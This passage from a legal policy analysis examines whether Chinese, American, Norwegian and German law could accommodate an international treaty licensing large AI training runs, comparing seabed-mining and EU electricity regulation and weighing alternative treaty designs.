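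### Ceding sovereignty

Chinese scholars have argued for decades about *zhuquan rangdu*, the ceding of sovereignty, often with the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind. Some hold that sovereignty is indivisible and that no state can give part of it away. Others distinguish sovereignty from the exercise of particular powers, which a state may consent to limit or share. The second view resembles the German Federal Constitutional Court's explanation that Germany does not literally transfer its powers when it lets outside decisions apply.

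The disagreement matters less in practice than its wording suggests, because even a scholar who thinks sovereignty is indivisible can describe WTO membership as an exercise of it. A supporter of the draft agreement could describe the American inspector's role the same way, because China would have agreed to it, would have the same power over American companies and could eventually withdraw. An opponent would answer that China does not control a decision if it must wait for an American signature before each run.

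Scholars also disagree about whether a ratified treaty automatically becomes part of Chinese law, and the rules vary by area of law. In court cases with a foreign element, the Civil Procedure Law gives treaties priority over its own rules, except where China has made a reservation. In trade cases, however, judges reviewing an official's decision apply Chinese statutes and regulations, under rules the Supreme People's Court issued in 2002. If a provision has several reasonable meanings, they choose the one that fits China's treaty commitments. Permission to train a model has more in common with trade regulation than with court procedure, so a court probably wouldn't enforce the inspector's refusal without a Chinese statute or regulation to support it.

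### Data and export controls

The draft agreement would conflict with Chinese law even before the inspector refused anything. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies unless Chinese authorities approve. If a violation has serious consequences, a company can be fined up to five million yuan (about $730,000) and lose its business license. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar rule for personal information and classifies medical data as sensitive.

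Both laws would cover the cancer company's patient records. An American inspector works for a foreign government and enforces limits on what companies may do, so Chinese officials could easily regard the inspector as part of a law enforcement body. The draft's ban on inspectors taking data away may not help, because the Data Security Law applies to "providing" data even if the data stays in the country. The Coalition Technical Body is harder to classify because it would belong to an international organization, not a foreign state. China's separate rules on sending important data and health information abroad could still apply to it.

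Export controls could affect the training code. AsiaOne reported that in October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Technology that is already public would be exempt. If the cancer company's code contained a listed technology that was not yet public, reporting it to the coalition's staff might require an export license.

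None of these rules bans foreign inspection. The Data Security Law requires the authorities to handle foreign requests under China's laws and treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A ratified treaty could therefore provide a basis for approval, and the commerce ministry could exempt reports to the coalition. But until Chinese officials granted approval or an exemption, a company could be punished at home for cooperating with the American inspector.

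### China's record under other treaties

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections. The international inspectors, whose powers Yoo thought unconstitutional in the United States, only verify what Chinese factories do. Under Chinese regulations first issued in 1995, companies need a permit from a Chinese ministry to make the most dangerous chemicals. China does accept outside approval for deep-seabed exploration, for which the companies it sponsors need contracts from an international authority, but that work takes place beyond Chinese territory.

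A dispute over auditors is a closer parallel to the draft agreement because it involved American inspectors. For years, China refused to let the American audit regulator examine the records of firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. It cited sovereignty and state secrets, and its revised Securities Law of 2019 bars foreign regulators from investigating directly in China. In response, Congress passed a law in 2020 under which those companies could be removed from American exchanges. The two countries' regulators reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined the audit records in Hong Kong that autumn.

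In describing the deal, the American regulator stressed that it alone chose which audits to examine and could see complete records, while the Chinese regulator stressed that the Americans would obtain documents through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in interviews. China kept the statutory ban, which allows cooperation between regulators. When the consequences of refusing became serious enough, the government found a procedure that it could reconcile with its principle. The inspectors could report what they found but could not order a company in China to stop anything.

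China has changed its laws after losing trade cases at the WTO. In 2009, a WTO panel found that China was wrong to deny copyright to works that its censors had banned, and the Standing Committee amended the Copyright Law the next year. After losing another case in 2014, China ended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. In both cases, the ruling bound the Chinese state, and Chinese institutions then chose how to comply. China had a chance to escape such rulings when the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, but it joined a substitute appeals system in 2020.

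China, by contrast, has never accepted the 2016 arbitration award on the South China Sea. The Philippines began the case in 2013 under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996, but China refused to take part. In July 2016, the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of that sea. China's foreign ministry declared the award "null and void" the same day.

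The government's legal objection was that it had not consented. It argued that the case was really about ownership of islands, which the convention does not cover, and about sea boundaries, which it had excluded from compulsory arbitration in 2006. It did not argue that the Chinese constitution prevents an international tribunal from ruling against China. By ratifying the draft agreement, China would expressly consent to the American inspector's power, which would make this objection much weaker. The episode is still a reason to doubt that China would obey an outside decision on a matter its leaders consider vital.

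### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the agreement on November 6. Its one-sentence decision, which appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), does not discuss the Constitution. A foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organization had 38 founding members by then, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

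The organization has no power to license training. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the agreement article by article and lists the organization's functions, which include matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, helping members build their own abilities, coordinating technical standards and encouraging open-source projects. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Magliveras suggests that it might one day produce binding rules without a new treaty, but the functions he lists involve coordination and do not include giving orders to members or their companies.

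Every member of the organization sits on its Council, which tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision, and a meeting needs only two thirds of all members. With 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 of them could outvote China. China has therefore accepted that it could lose a vote in an AI organization, though losing would do it little harm while the organization cannot restrict Chinese companies. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

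Chinese officials have presented the lack of restrictions as an advantage. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a platform for exchange that will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development, and whose members are to work together on the basis of sovereign equality. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for limits that China considers justified, but the priorities in the report are training, joint research and industrial cooperation. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, traces this approach to a 2023 initiative in which China called for respect for national sovereignty in AI.

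The draft agreement also conflicts with how China has promoted the new organization. President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. At the same event, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Scher and colleagues would begin with a council of two, so China would have to explain to 37 partners why only it and the United States should decide which of their companies may train large models.

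### A legal bar or a policy

Sovereignty could be a legal bar to the American inspector's power, or a policy that China's leaders can set aside. The case for a legal bar rests on the Constitution's preamble and the Foreign Relations Law. Article 1 of that law lists safeguarding sovereignty among its purposes, and Articles 30 and 31 restrict which treaties China may join and how officials may apply them. If no Chinese authority could reverse the inspector's refusal, it looks like the kind of interference these texts are directed against.

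The case for a policy is stronger. Under Article 5 of the same law, the Communist Party leads foreign relations, and under Article 9 a central body, which Rudolf identifies as a Party commission, makes the strategy. The Standing Committee, which would have to enforce any legal bar, is not independent of the Party. Its legislative plan for 2026 requires it to ask the Party's central leadership for instructions on major legislative questions. If the leadership wanted the treaty, it is hard to imagine the Standing Committee finding it unconstitutional.

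The Foreign Relations Law may be mostly a statement of policy. Cheung (2023), in *China's new Foreign Relations Law*, reports that analysts abroad found little in it beyond President Xi's existing principles and initiatives. A law that restates the leadership's policy is unlikely to stop the leadership from changing it, but it does restrain everyone below the leadership. The Jamestown Foundation's *Characterizing China’s Rule of Law* explains that the law is partly meant to make government bodies act as the Party expects. An official in the commerce ministry could not safely agree to a foreign veto without approval from above.

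Even as a policy, sovereignty would be politically hard to set aside. The Constitution's preamble describes China after 1840 as "semi-colonial", and foreign control over Chinese institutions is a large part of that history. Robert Hart, a British subject formally employed by the Chinese government, ran China's customs service as Inspector-General from 1863 to 1911. A leader who let an American inspector stop work in a Chinese data center would invite comparison with that period. The best defense would be that a Chinese inspector would have the same power in the United States, since "equality and mutual benefit" is also one of the five principles.

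### The Chinese company and the American inspector

Suppose China has ratified the draft agreement, the Chinese inspector has approved the cancer model, and the American inspector refuses. If China has passed no implementing legislation, the company has probably broken no Chinese law by training the model. That would protect it less than the American company, because Chinese regulators often get their way by summoning a company's executives. In November 2020, they did this to the payments company Ant Group, and the Shanghai stock exchange halted its record share offering two days before trading was due to start.

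If a Chinese statute obliged a ministry to carry out the refusal, the company could try to sue the ministry. Chinese courts hear complaints about licenses, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in areas such as defense and foreign affairs. The ministry would argue that carrying out a security treaty with the United States is such an act. Even if a court took the case, it could review only whether the ministry had followed the statute, not the American inspector's reasons.

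The Chinese government might also disagree with the refusal, perhaps because it suspects that the inspector wanted to protect an American company working on a similar medical model. It could then cite Article 31, declare that enforcing the refusal would harm the public interest, and let the run proceed. The United States could protest and use the draft's dispute procedure, but no Chinese court would stop the run, and it would probably finish before the dispute was resolved.

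American negotiators would therefore have little reason to fear that Chinese constitutional law would prevent China from joining, but they would also have little reason to rely on Chinese law to make it comply. They would depend on inspections and chip monitoring to detect an unauthorized training run, and on the threat of retaliation to deter one. Chinese negotiators, by contrast, could complain that a single company in the United States might persuade a judge to block a license refusal that the president wanted to honor.

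If the Director-General refused the carve-out for the larger run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP, the refusal would be easier to reconcile with Chinese doctrine, because it would come from an organization to which China belonged and China would share control of the Director-General's appointment equally with the United States. But if the Director-General approved the run and the United States vetoed the carve-out, a decision made in Washington would again have stopped the Chinese company's project.

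## How seabed mining and Norwegian energy regulation handle the problem

Chinese companies that want to explore the deep seabed need a contract from the International Seabed Authority, whose council decides on each application. In the European Union's system for regulating electricity, which Norway joined, an EU agency drafts some of the decisions, but most of them reach companies in Norway only as orders from a Norwegian regulator. Opponents of each arrangement argued that it gave away national power. Those in the United States have so far kept the country out of the Seabed Authority, but those in Norway lost in the Norwegian Supreme Court.

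### How the Seabed Authority approves a project

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the seabed beyond national jurisdiction "the Area". Article 137 bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of it and gives all rights in its minerals to "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act" (International Seabed Authority, *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement*, 2025). Most of the commercial interest is in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

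A private company needs a sponsoring state to apply. The state must belong to the convention and accepts responsibility for the company's compliance. The company submits a plan of work with an assessment of the likely environmental effects. A commission of legal and technical experts reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the Authority's 36-member council.

The council's voting rule favors applicants. If the experts recommend approval, the council can reject the plan only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in each of four chambers, groups of states with different interests in the minerals. If the council does not decide by the deadline, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. An approved plan becomes a contract between the Authority and the company. The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) sets the length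 of an exploration plan at 15 years and lets the company apply for extensions of up to five years each. The council must grant an extension if the company has tried in good faith to comply but could not get ready to mine for reasons beyond its control, or if market conditions do not justify mining.

UK Seabed Resources, then owned by the British arm of the American defense company Lockheed Martin, applied to the International Seabed Authority for a contract on May 23, 2012. The Authority's Council approved the application on July 26 (*Decision of the Council relating to a request for approval*, 2012), and the contract took effect the following February. Lockheed Martin needed British sponsorship because the United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

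The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of March 2026. Nineteen are for nodules, eight for sulphide deposits and four for metal-rich crusts. Chinese companies and agencies have five contracts. Russia, South Korea and India have three each, counting state bodies and sponsored companies, and France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom have two each. A federal agency holds both German contracts. Poland has one, and a consortium of Poland, Russia and four other states has another. The remaining seven belong to companies sponsored by Belgium, Singapore, Jamaica and four Pacific island states.

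Nobody has a contract to mine commercially yet. The Authority has been drafting rules for mining since 2014, and its council again failed to finish them in July 2026, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Negotiations will resume in March 2027. The Authority has therefore never had to stop a company that had found valuable minerals and was ready to mine them, so its record is better evidence about approvals than about refusals.

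### The objections in the Senate

President Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules. He objected that the United States had no assured influence on the council, that companies would have to share their technology, and that other countries could later amend the mining rules without American consent. The 1994 agreement removed the compulsory technology transfers and the amendment procedure. It also guaranteed the United States a council seat if the country joined. President Bill Clinton sent the convention and the agreement to the Senate that year. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed them in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate has never voted on them. By July 2012, 34 senators had announced their opposition, just enough to defeat a treaty.

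The opponents' main complaint was that American companies would need permission from a body in which other governments could outvote the United States, which they saw as a loss of sovereignty. Senators Rob Portman and Kelly Ayotte wrote in 2012 that they did not expect the Authority and the convention's tribunals to serve American interests better than ordinary negotiation would. Critics also objected that mining companies would pay the Authority, which would share the money among other countries. Some senators called this an international tax.

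State Department officials replied that the Authority could not tax anyone and had no jurisdiction over American territory. It could regulate mining only where the United States claimed no sovereignty. They also pointed out that the council adopts revenue-sharing rules by consensus, so the United States could block any it disliked.

Consensus does not apply to individual applications, so the United States could not decide these alone. But it would need only one other vote in the four-member chamber for the largest consumers of the minerals to protect a plan that the experts had recommended. If two members voted against rejecting the plan, the chamber would have no majority for rejection and the plan would go ahead. An American company would be much safer from a hostile government under the seabed rules than under the draft AI agreement, which lets one Chinese inspector refuse a training run.

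The convention's court for mining disputes, the Seabed Disputes Chamber in Hamburg, raised a more technical constitutional problem. Countries that join the convention must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would the judgments of their own highest court. The treaties in *Medellín v. Texas* lacked such wording, and Justice John Paul Stevens quoted the clause in that case as a contrast. If the clause took effect directly, American judges might have to enforce a foreign tribunal's ruling against an American company without examining it. The Foreign Relations Committee's 2007 resolution responded by declaring that the chamber's decisions would be enforceable only under a statute and subject to whatever review the Constitution requires.

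### American licenses for the international seabed

The United States created its own licensing system before the convention was finished. The Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a federal agency, license American citizens and companies to explore and mine in international waters. In the act, Congress disclaimed any sovereignty over the seabed and relied instead on its power over Americans, wherever they are.

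President Trump revived this system in April 2025. His executive order, the White House's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), presents seabed minerals as a way to reduce dependence on foreign adversaries and directs agencies to speed up licensing. According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America’s Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), the United States is to lead in seabed mining "both within and beyond national jurisdiction". The order still leaves some room for international cooperation, since it also calls for a study of whether countries could share the benefits, as the law firm Akin's *Unleashing America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) notes.

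The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, applied to NOAA that year through an American subsidiary. NOAA has since certified the company's application to explore, the first such certification since Trump returned to office. Two conservation groups sued on September 30, 2026, because NOAA had not published the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on both its exploration license and its mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other firms have followed it. In June, NOAA found a second company's application in "substantial compliance" with the requirements (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining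 Move*, 2026).

The Metals Company's American subsidiary wants many of the same areas that its other subsidiaries already explore under contracts with the Seabed Authority. The convention bars its members from recognizing rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. The United States never accepted that duty, and lawyers dispute whether its licenses are lawful under international law. Mondaq's *Navigating the legal depths of deep sea mining* adds that it is unclear how anyone would settle a conflict between an American licensee and one of the Authority's contractors over the same area.

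The Authority's council responded in July 2025 by ordering an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their contracts. Nauru Ocean Resources, a Metals Company subsidiary sponsored by the island state of Nauru, challenged the inquiry as unlawful before the Seabed Disputes Chamber in June 2026. The judges did not suspend the inquiry, but they unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give the company a reasonable time to answer, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). They stressed that they would not judge how the Authority had used its discretion, because the convention forbids them to. The same month, the council found that the company met the criteria for an extension and gave it five more years, although its sister company was still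 seeking American permits.

Companies can therefore sue the Seabed Authority, which is more than the draft AI agreement offers. Under the convention, even a qualified, sponsored applicant that is refused a contract can sue. But the ban on reviewing the Authority's discretion might mean that these rights don't meet the German minimum, which requires a body that can examine both the facts and the law.

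### Whether the seabed is a special case

The Authority's power is easy to reconcile with national constitutions partly because no government had the power to license mining in the Area as its own territory. Joining does not require a country to let foreign officials give orders in its factories. The convention also requires the coastal state's prior consent if mining in the Area might take minerals within national jurisdiction. In November 2026, the United States awarded its first deep-sea mineral exploration leases in federal waters, after a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. The company did not need the Seabed Authority's permission for these leases.

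Governments also have power over their own citizens abroad, so territory is only part of the explanation. The 1980 act shows that a state can license its companies to mine a seabed it does not own. A state that joins the convention gives up the freedom to do this alone, but it can still refuse to sponsor a company. The Authority cannot approve a private company without a sponsor, though it may turn down a sponsored one.

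The Authority's power is also easier to accept because companies agree to be bound by it. A contractor asks for and signs a contract, which gives it exclusive rights to an area it could not otherwise claim. Under Justice Thomas's theory of delegation, exploring the seabed looks more like a privilege than the use of one's own property. A company that trains an AI model on its own chips, by contrast, needs nothing from an international body except permission.

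International approval can also work inside national territory. The European Central Bank has had the final say on banking licenses in the euro area since 2014. But it belongs to a union with its own parliament and courts, and the union's members had accepted far-reaching transfers of power long before. The Seabed Authority did not need much of this constitutional groundwork because its decisions apply where no state is sovereign.

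### How a European decision reaches a Norwegian company

Norway is not a member of the EU, but it takes part in the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), together with Iceland and Liechtenstein. Power cables connect it to several EU countries. In 2009, the EU adopted a package of energy laws and set up the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER), which can settle certain disputes between national regulators about cross-border cables. Norway had to find a way to take part in this system without taking orders from an EU agency.

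The solution was to add two steps between ACER and the company. ACER sends a draft decision to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which monitors the three non-EU countries' compliance with EEA law. The Surveillance Authority adopts the decision and addresses it to Norway's Energy Regulatory Authority, which then issues its own order to the company. This is usually Statnett, the state enterprise that runs the national grid and the cables abroad.

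ACER can start this process only if the national regulators have failed to agree within six months or have jointly asked it to decide. The questions are mostly technical, such as how to allocate a cable's capacity or divide the income when demand exceeds that capacity. Neither ACER nor the Surveillance Authority can set electricity prices or order a new cable.

When the Supreme Court ruled in October 2023, Norway had received only one such decision. That April, the Surveillance Authority had assigned Norway's cables to regions within which grid operators calculate capacity together. Cables to other Nordic countries went into one region, and those to Germany and the Netherlands into another. The Norwegian regulator issued its order to Statnett almost four months later, on August 18.

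The Surveillance Authority also has a separate power to act directly against energy companies. If the Norwegian authorities fail to supply certain information, it can demand the information from a company and fine the company up to 1 percent of its annual turnover. The company can challenge the fine only before the EFTA Court in Luxembourg. The European Commission has the same power over companies in the EU but had never used it by the time of the judgment.

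### Norway's thresholds and the 2023 judgment

Norway's parliament, the Storting, can usually approve important treaties by an ordinary majority under Article 26 of the constitution. Letting an international organization exercise powers that normally belong to Norwegian authorities requires three quarters of the votes cast under Article 115, or 127 votes if all 169 members vote. At least two thirds of the members must be present. Article 115 covers only organizations that Norway belongs to or will join, so a major transfer to any other organization needs a constitutional amendment.

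Between these rules, the Storting has developed an exception that does not appear in the constitution's text. An ordinary majority is enough if the transfer is "of limited significance". The Storting had used this exception 22 times for EEA matters by 2023. In March 2018, it voted 72 to 24 against requiring a three-quarters majority for the energy package, and approved it by an ordinary majority.

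The campaign group No to the EU sued the government because it considered the package a surrender of sovereignty to ACER. In the Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-2030-P* (2023), all 17 justices who heard the case rejected the claim. They considered what kind of power Norway had transferred, how much discretion went with it, how far Norway could take part in the decisions, and how those decisions would affect society. Electricity is vital to the country, but the powers were narrow and applied only when the national regulators had not settled the matter.

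No to the EU argued that southern Norway would end up with German electricity prices. The justices replied that prices depend mainly on the weather, fuel costs and cable capacity, and that any effect of the transferred powers would be marginal. They also distinguished those powers from the common energy market, which Norway had accepted as an international obligation. Such an obligation does not count as a transfer of power, however much it affects people's bills.

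The group also argued that the justices should consider earlier transfers in the same field, because otherwise the Storting could split a large transfer into small ones and never need a three-quarters majority. The justices acknowledged this danger but found no duty to add the transfers together. Neither the constitution's wording nor the Storting's practice supported such a duty, and it would be hard to decide which earlier transfers to count. They left open whether there might be exceptions. This is the least reassuring part of the judgment, because a majority that wants to avoid the higher threshold usually controls how its proposals are divided.

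### Is the Norwegian regulator a formality?

The most important argument made by the group No to the EU was that Norway's energy regulator was really a European body. EU law requires the regulator to be independent, so no Norwegian minister may tell it how to decide. But it must carry out the Surveillance Authority's decisions, which follow ACER's drafts. The group concluded that ACER was making binding decisions in Norway through the Authority and the regulator.

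The justices accepted much of this description, including that the Surveillance Authority was unlikely to depart from a draft. The Norwegian regulator could do little more than check whether the Surveillance Authority had exceeded its powers and whether Norwegian law provided a basis for the order. Both sides in the case agreed that Norway had transferred power, and so did the justices. An order to a Norwegian agency would normally be only an international obligation, because the government could still decide how to respond. Here the government had lost that control because of the rule that keeps politicians out of energy regulation, and this helped turn an ordinary treaty duty into a transfer of power.

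But they did not agree that the regulator was a European body. Norway had set it up, its staff were subject to Norwegian law, and companies could appeal its orders to a Norwegian board and then to Norwegian courts. The Supreme Court of Norway's official summary, *The ACER case* (2023), places this arrangement "at the extreme of what can be considered a transfer". The extra steps made an ordinary majority easier to justify, although they did not remove the constitutional question.

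The critics are right that the regulator has almost no influence on what a decision requires. Its signature still matters legally, because the company receives an order under Norwegian law and can ask a Norwegian judge whether the regulator had power to issue it. But if the company's real complaint is that the Surveillance Authority chose a bad solution, the EFTA Court reviews that decision, and a Norwegian judge could probably do little.

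The political dispute continued after the judgment. In January 2025, the Centre Party left Norway's coalition government over plans to adopt three directives from the EU's next energy package.

### Signatures, effects and majorities

| | Seabed exploration | Norwegian electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the decision | The Seabed Authority, in a contract with the company | The Norwegian regulator, after the EFTA Surveillance Authority has adopted ACER's draft |
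| Whom it binds | The company by contract, while its sponsoring state must make sure it complies | The Surveillance Authority's decision binds the regulator, whose order binds the company |
| Majority needed | Two thirds of the senators voting in the United States, an ordinary majority in Norway | An ordinary majority, because the transfer was of limited significance |

Norway's membership of the Seabed Authority shows that letting an international body sign contracts does not automatically require a larger majority in the Storting. According to the Supreme Court of Norway, the Storting has used the three-quarters procedure for only two treaty decisions since 1962: joining the EEA in 1992 and taking part in EU financial supervision in 2016. Norway's 1996 ratification of the Law of the Sea convention, under which the Authority signs the contracts, was not one of them, so an ordinary majority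 must have been enough.

Routing decisions through the Surveillance Authority does not always avoid the higher threshold, as the 2016 decision shows. Much as with electricity, EU agencies draft decisions on financial supervision and the Surveillance Authority adopts them. But these decisions can bind individual financial firms directly, and the Storting required a three-quarters majority to approve the arrangement.

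## Designs that keep the binding decision with a national authority

Drafters of an AI treaty can copy Norway's electricity rules, under which a national regulator signs the order sent to the company. They can keep the same limit on training and change only who signs a license refusal. This removes some constitutional objections but does little to address others.

### Direct approval and two keys

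Under direct international approval, the treaty body issues the refusal itself and the company must obey it. The draft by Scher and colleagues would treat a German company this way, because neither inspector represents Germany. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends an international network of government AI safety institutes with authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. Approval would be international if the network voted on a pause and its order bound companies in every member state, but it would stay national if each institute issued orders only for its own country.

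A two-key design requires both a national permit and the consent of an international body or a foreign government. The draft would apply this design to American and Chinese companies, since one of the two inspectors comes from their own government. The second consent protects against a government that approves a dangerous run, but it doesn't help the American cancer company, because the Chinese inspector's refusal ends the project even though the American government has agreed. The objections about delegation, appointments and presidential control are therefore as strong as they are against direct approval.

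A requirement for foreign consent is easier to defend when it covers something the foreign country supplied. Australia exports uranium only to countries that agree to seek its consent before reprocessing the used fuel, and the United States is one of them. A treaty could similarly let a country that sells AI chips require an inspector's approval for large runs on them. The German company would have accepted the condition when it bought the hardware. But this gives other countries little leverage over the United States, because American companies design the best chips.

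### A ceiling with national permits inside it

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits members' holdings of the most dangerous chemicals but leaves each member's government to approve the laboratories that make them. Each member may hold at most one tonne of these chemicals in total, and only for purposes such as medicine, research and testing protective equipment. The convention's inspectors check the quantities but do not choose the laboratories.

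An AI treaty could likewise set a maximum size for a training run and let national authorities license anything smaller. Suppose the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP. The American company's cancer model needs half that, so the Commerce Department alone decides, without the Chinese inspector's signature. If the department refuses, the company can sue it in an American court. The larger run of 3 x 10^24 FLOP exceeds the ceiling, so the department has to refuse it, but Congress knew the ceiling when it passed the statute. A serious delegation problem arises only if the treaty's council can later lower the ceiling without approval from Congress and without following a fixed formula.

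The treaty could also give each country a yearly budget for exempted training. With a budget of 10^25 FLOP, the United States could license three runs of 3 x 10^24 and have enough left for two cancer models. A budget discourages favoritism, because a permit for one American company leaves less for the others. But it does not ensure that permitted runs are safe, and governments would argue bitterly over the size of each share.

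### An official who has to follow the international decision

Drafters could instead keep the inspectors and write a national statute that requires a ministry to deny a license whenever an inspector refuses approval. The ministry would sign the denial but have no discretion to grant the license.

Mandatory duties are common in administration. A land registrar must record a valid deed, for example, and this does not give the seller control of the land registry. However, the legislature has defined what makes a deed valid. A statute that requires the ministry to follow every refusal by the international body specifies who decides without setting criteria for the decision.

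Requiring a domestic signature solves some problems in the United States. No judge has to enforce a foreign official's order, and the company has an American defendant to sue. But unlike the agency in *Consumers' Research*, the Commerce Department could not reject the outside advice, so the signature alone probably would not make the statute constitutional. The government could still defend the statute by citing the drug law that ties Drug Enforcement Administration decisions to United Nations votes.

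In Germany, the company could sue the ministry. A dispute about United Nations sanctions suggests that judges might examine more than whether the inspector had refused. In October 2001, a Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Union, which had no discretion to leave him out, copied the list into its own law and froze his assets. In *Kadi* (2008), the European Court of Justice reviewed the EU measure anyway and annulled it as far as it concerned him, because nobody had told him the evidence or given him a hearing. The court left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct the mistake, and the EU sent him a summary of reasons and listed him again. In 2013, the court ruled for him again because the EU had produced no evidence to support the accusations.

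Kadi could challenge the freeze on his assets because the EU had imposed it through its own act. But the EU could not justify the freeze without information that the Security Council committee held, and the annulment put its member states at risk of breaching their duties to the United Nations. A German ministry bound by an inspector's unexplained refusal would be in the same position. The ministry might lose for lack of reasons if the court reviewed the refusal properly, but if the court deferred to the inspector, the company would get no meaningful review.

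A limited power to reject the inspector's decisions would make the design much safer. The statute could require the ministry to follow a refusal unless the inspector gave no reasons, relied on a ground outside the treaty, or violated a constitutional right. The ministry would rarely need the power. It is uncertain whether such narrow grounds would satisfy American judges.

Chinese courts are unlikely to examine the inspector's reasons, but a ministry's signature on the order would let the government present it as an exercise of Chinese sovereignty, much as it presented the 2022 audit inspections.

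### An official who must only consider it

Few legal doubts remain if the national authority may reject the international body's decisions. Congress chose this design for Security Council sanctions in 1945, when it provided that the president "may" carry them out. In 1971, Congress allowed imports of chrome from Southern Rhodesia, a breakaway British colony, in breach of a United Nations embargo. Opponents of the imports sued, and in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) the D.C. Circuit held that Congress was free to breach the country's treaty obligation.

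A duty to consider a non-binding opinion can still come with strict timing rules. Under the Euratom Treaty, which governs nuclear energy in the EU, a government must send the European Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, and the Commission has six months to give an opinion. France authorized discharges from its power station at Cattenom, close to the German border, before it sent the data. The German state of Saarland, among others, challenged the authorization. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that France had to send the data before authorizing the discharges, reasoning that the Commission's opinion could influence the decision only if it arrived before the decision was made.

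Under a similar rule, the American company would apply to the Commerce Department, and the Chinese inspector would have 30 days to object. The department would have to answer any objection in writing. If it granted the license, the company could start training, and China could protest but not stop the run. If it denied the license, it would have to defend the denial under American law and could not simply point to China's objection. The treaty should promise no more than this procedure. Otherwise, the United States would violate the treaty each time the department disagreed with an inspector.

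### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and colleagues proposed an international organization that would certify countries whose rules and enforcement met agreed standards. National regulators would oversee companies. Members could refuse to import products made with an uncertified country's AI, or to export AI chips to that country.

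Aviation already uses roughly this design. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets safety standards and audits governments, which license their own airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration also rates foreign governments against those standards. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until it restored the rating in September 2023.

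Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines certification with control over chips. National regulators might eventually have to approve large training runs in advance, much as they approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor the national systems, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this is practical because many of the steps in making advanced chips are each done by only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under comparable export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

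The German company's cancer model would need only a German license, and the agency could not refuse it. But if inspectors found that the German regulator approved everything it received, Germany could lose its certificate, and the company might then be unable to buy its 800 chips. This could happen even if the company's own application was excellent, and the company would probably have no case against the agency. Under German law, the loss of the certificate would not count as an order with direct consequences for the company, so there would be only slight concern that Germany had transferred sovereign powers.

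Certification would also raise little constitutional doubt in the United States. Congress could ban chip exports to uncertified countries, as it once made import duties depend on how other countries treated American goods. The practical weakness is that losing a certificate would hurt Germany, which imports its chips, far more than the United States. Belfield's plan also focuses on the five to ten largest companies. A threshold as low as 10^22 FLOP would cover many more, which would make checking national regulators much harder.

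### A shared facility

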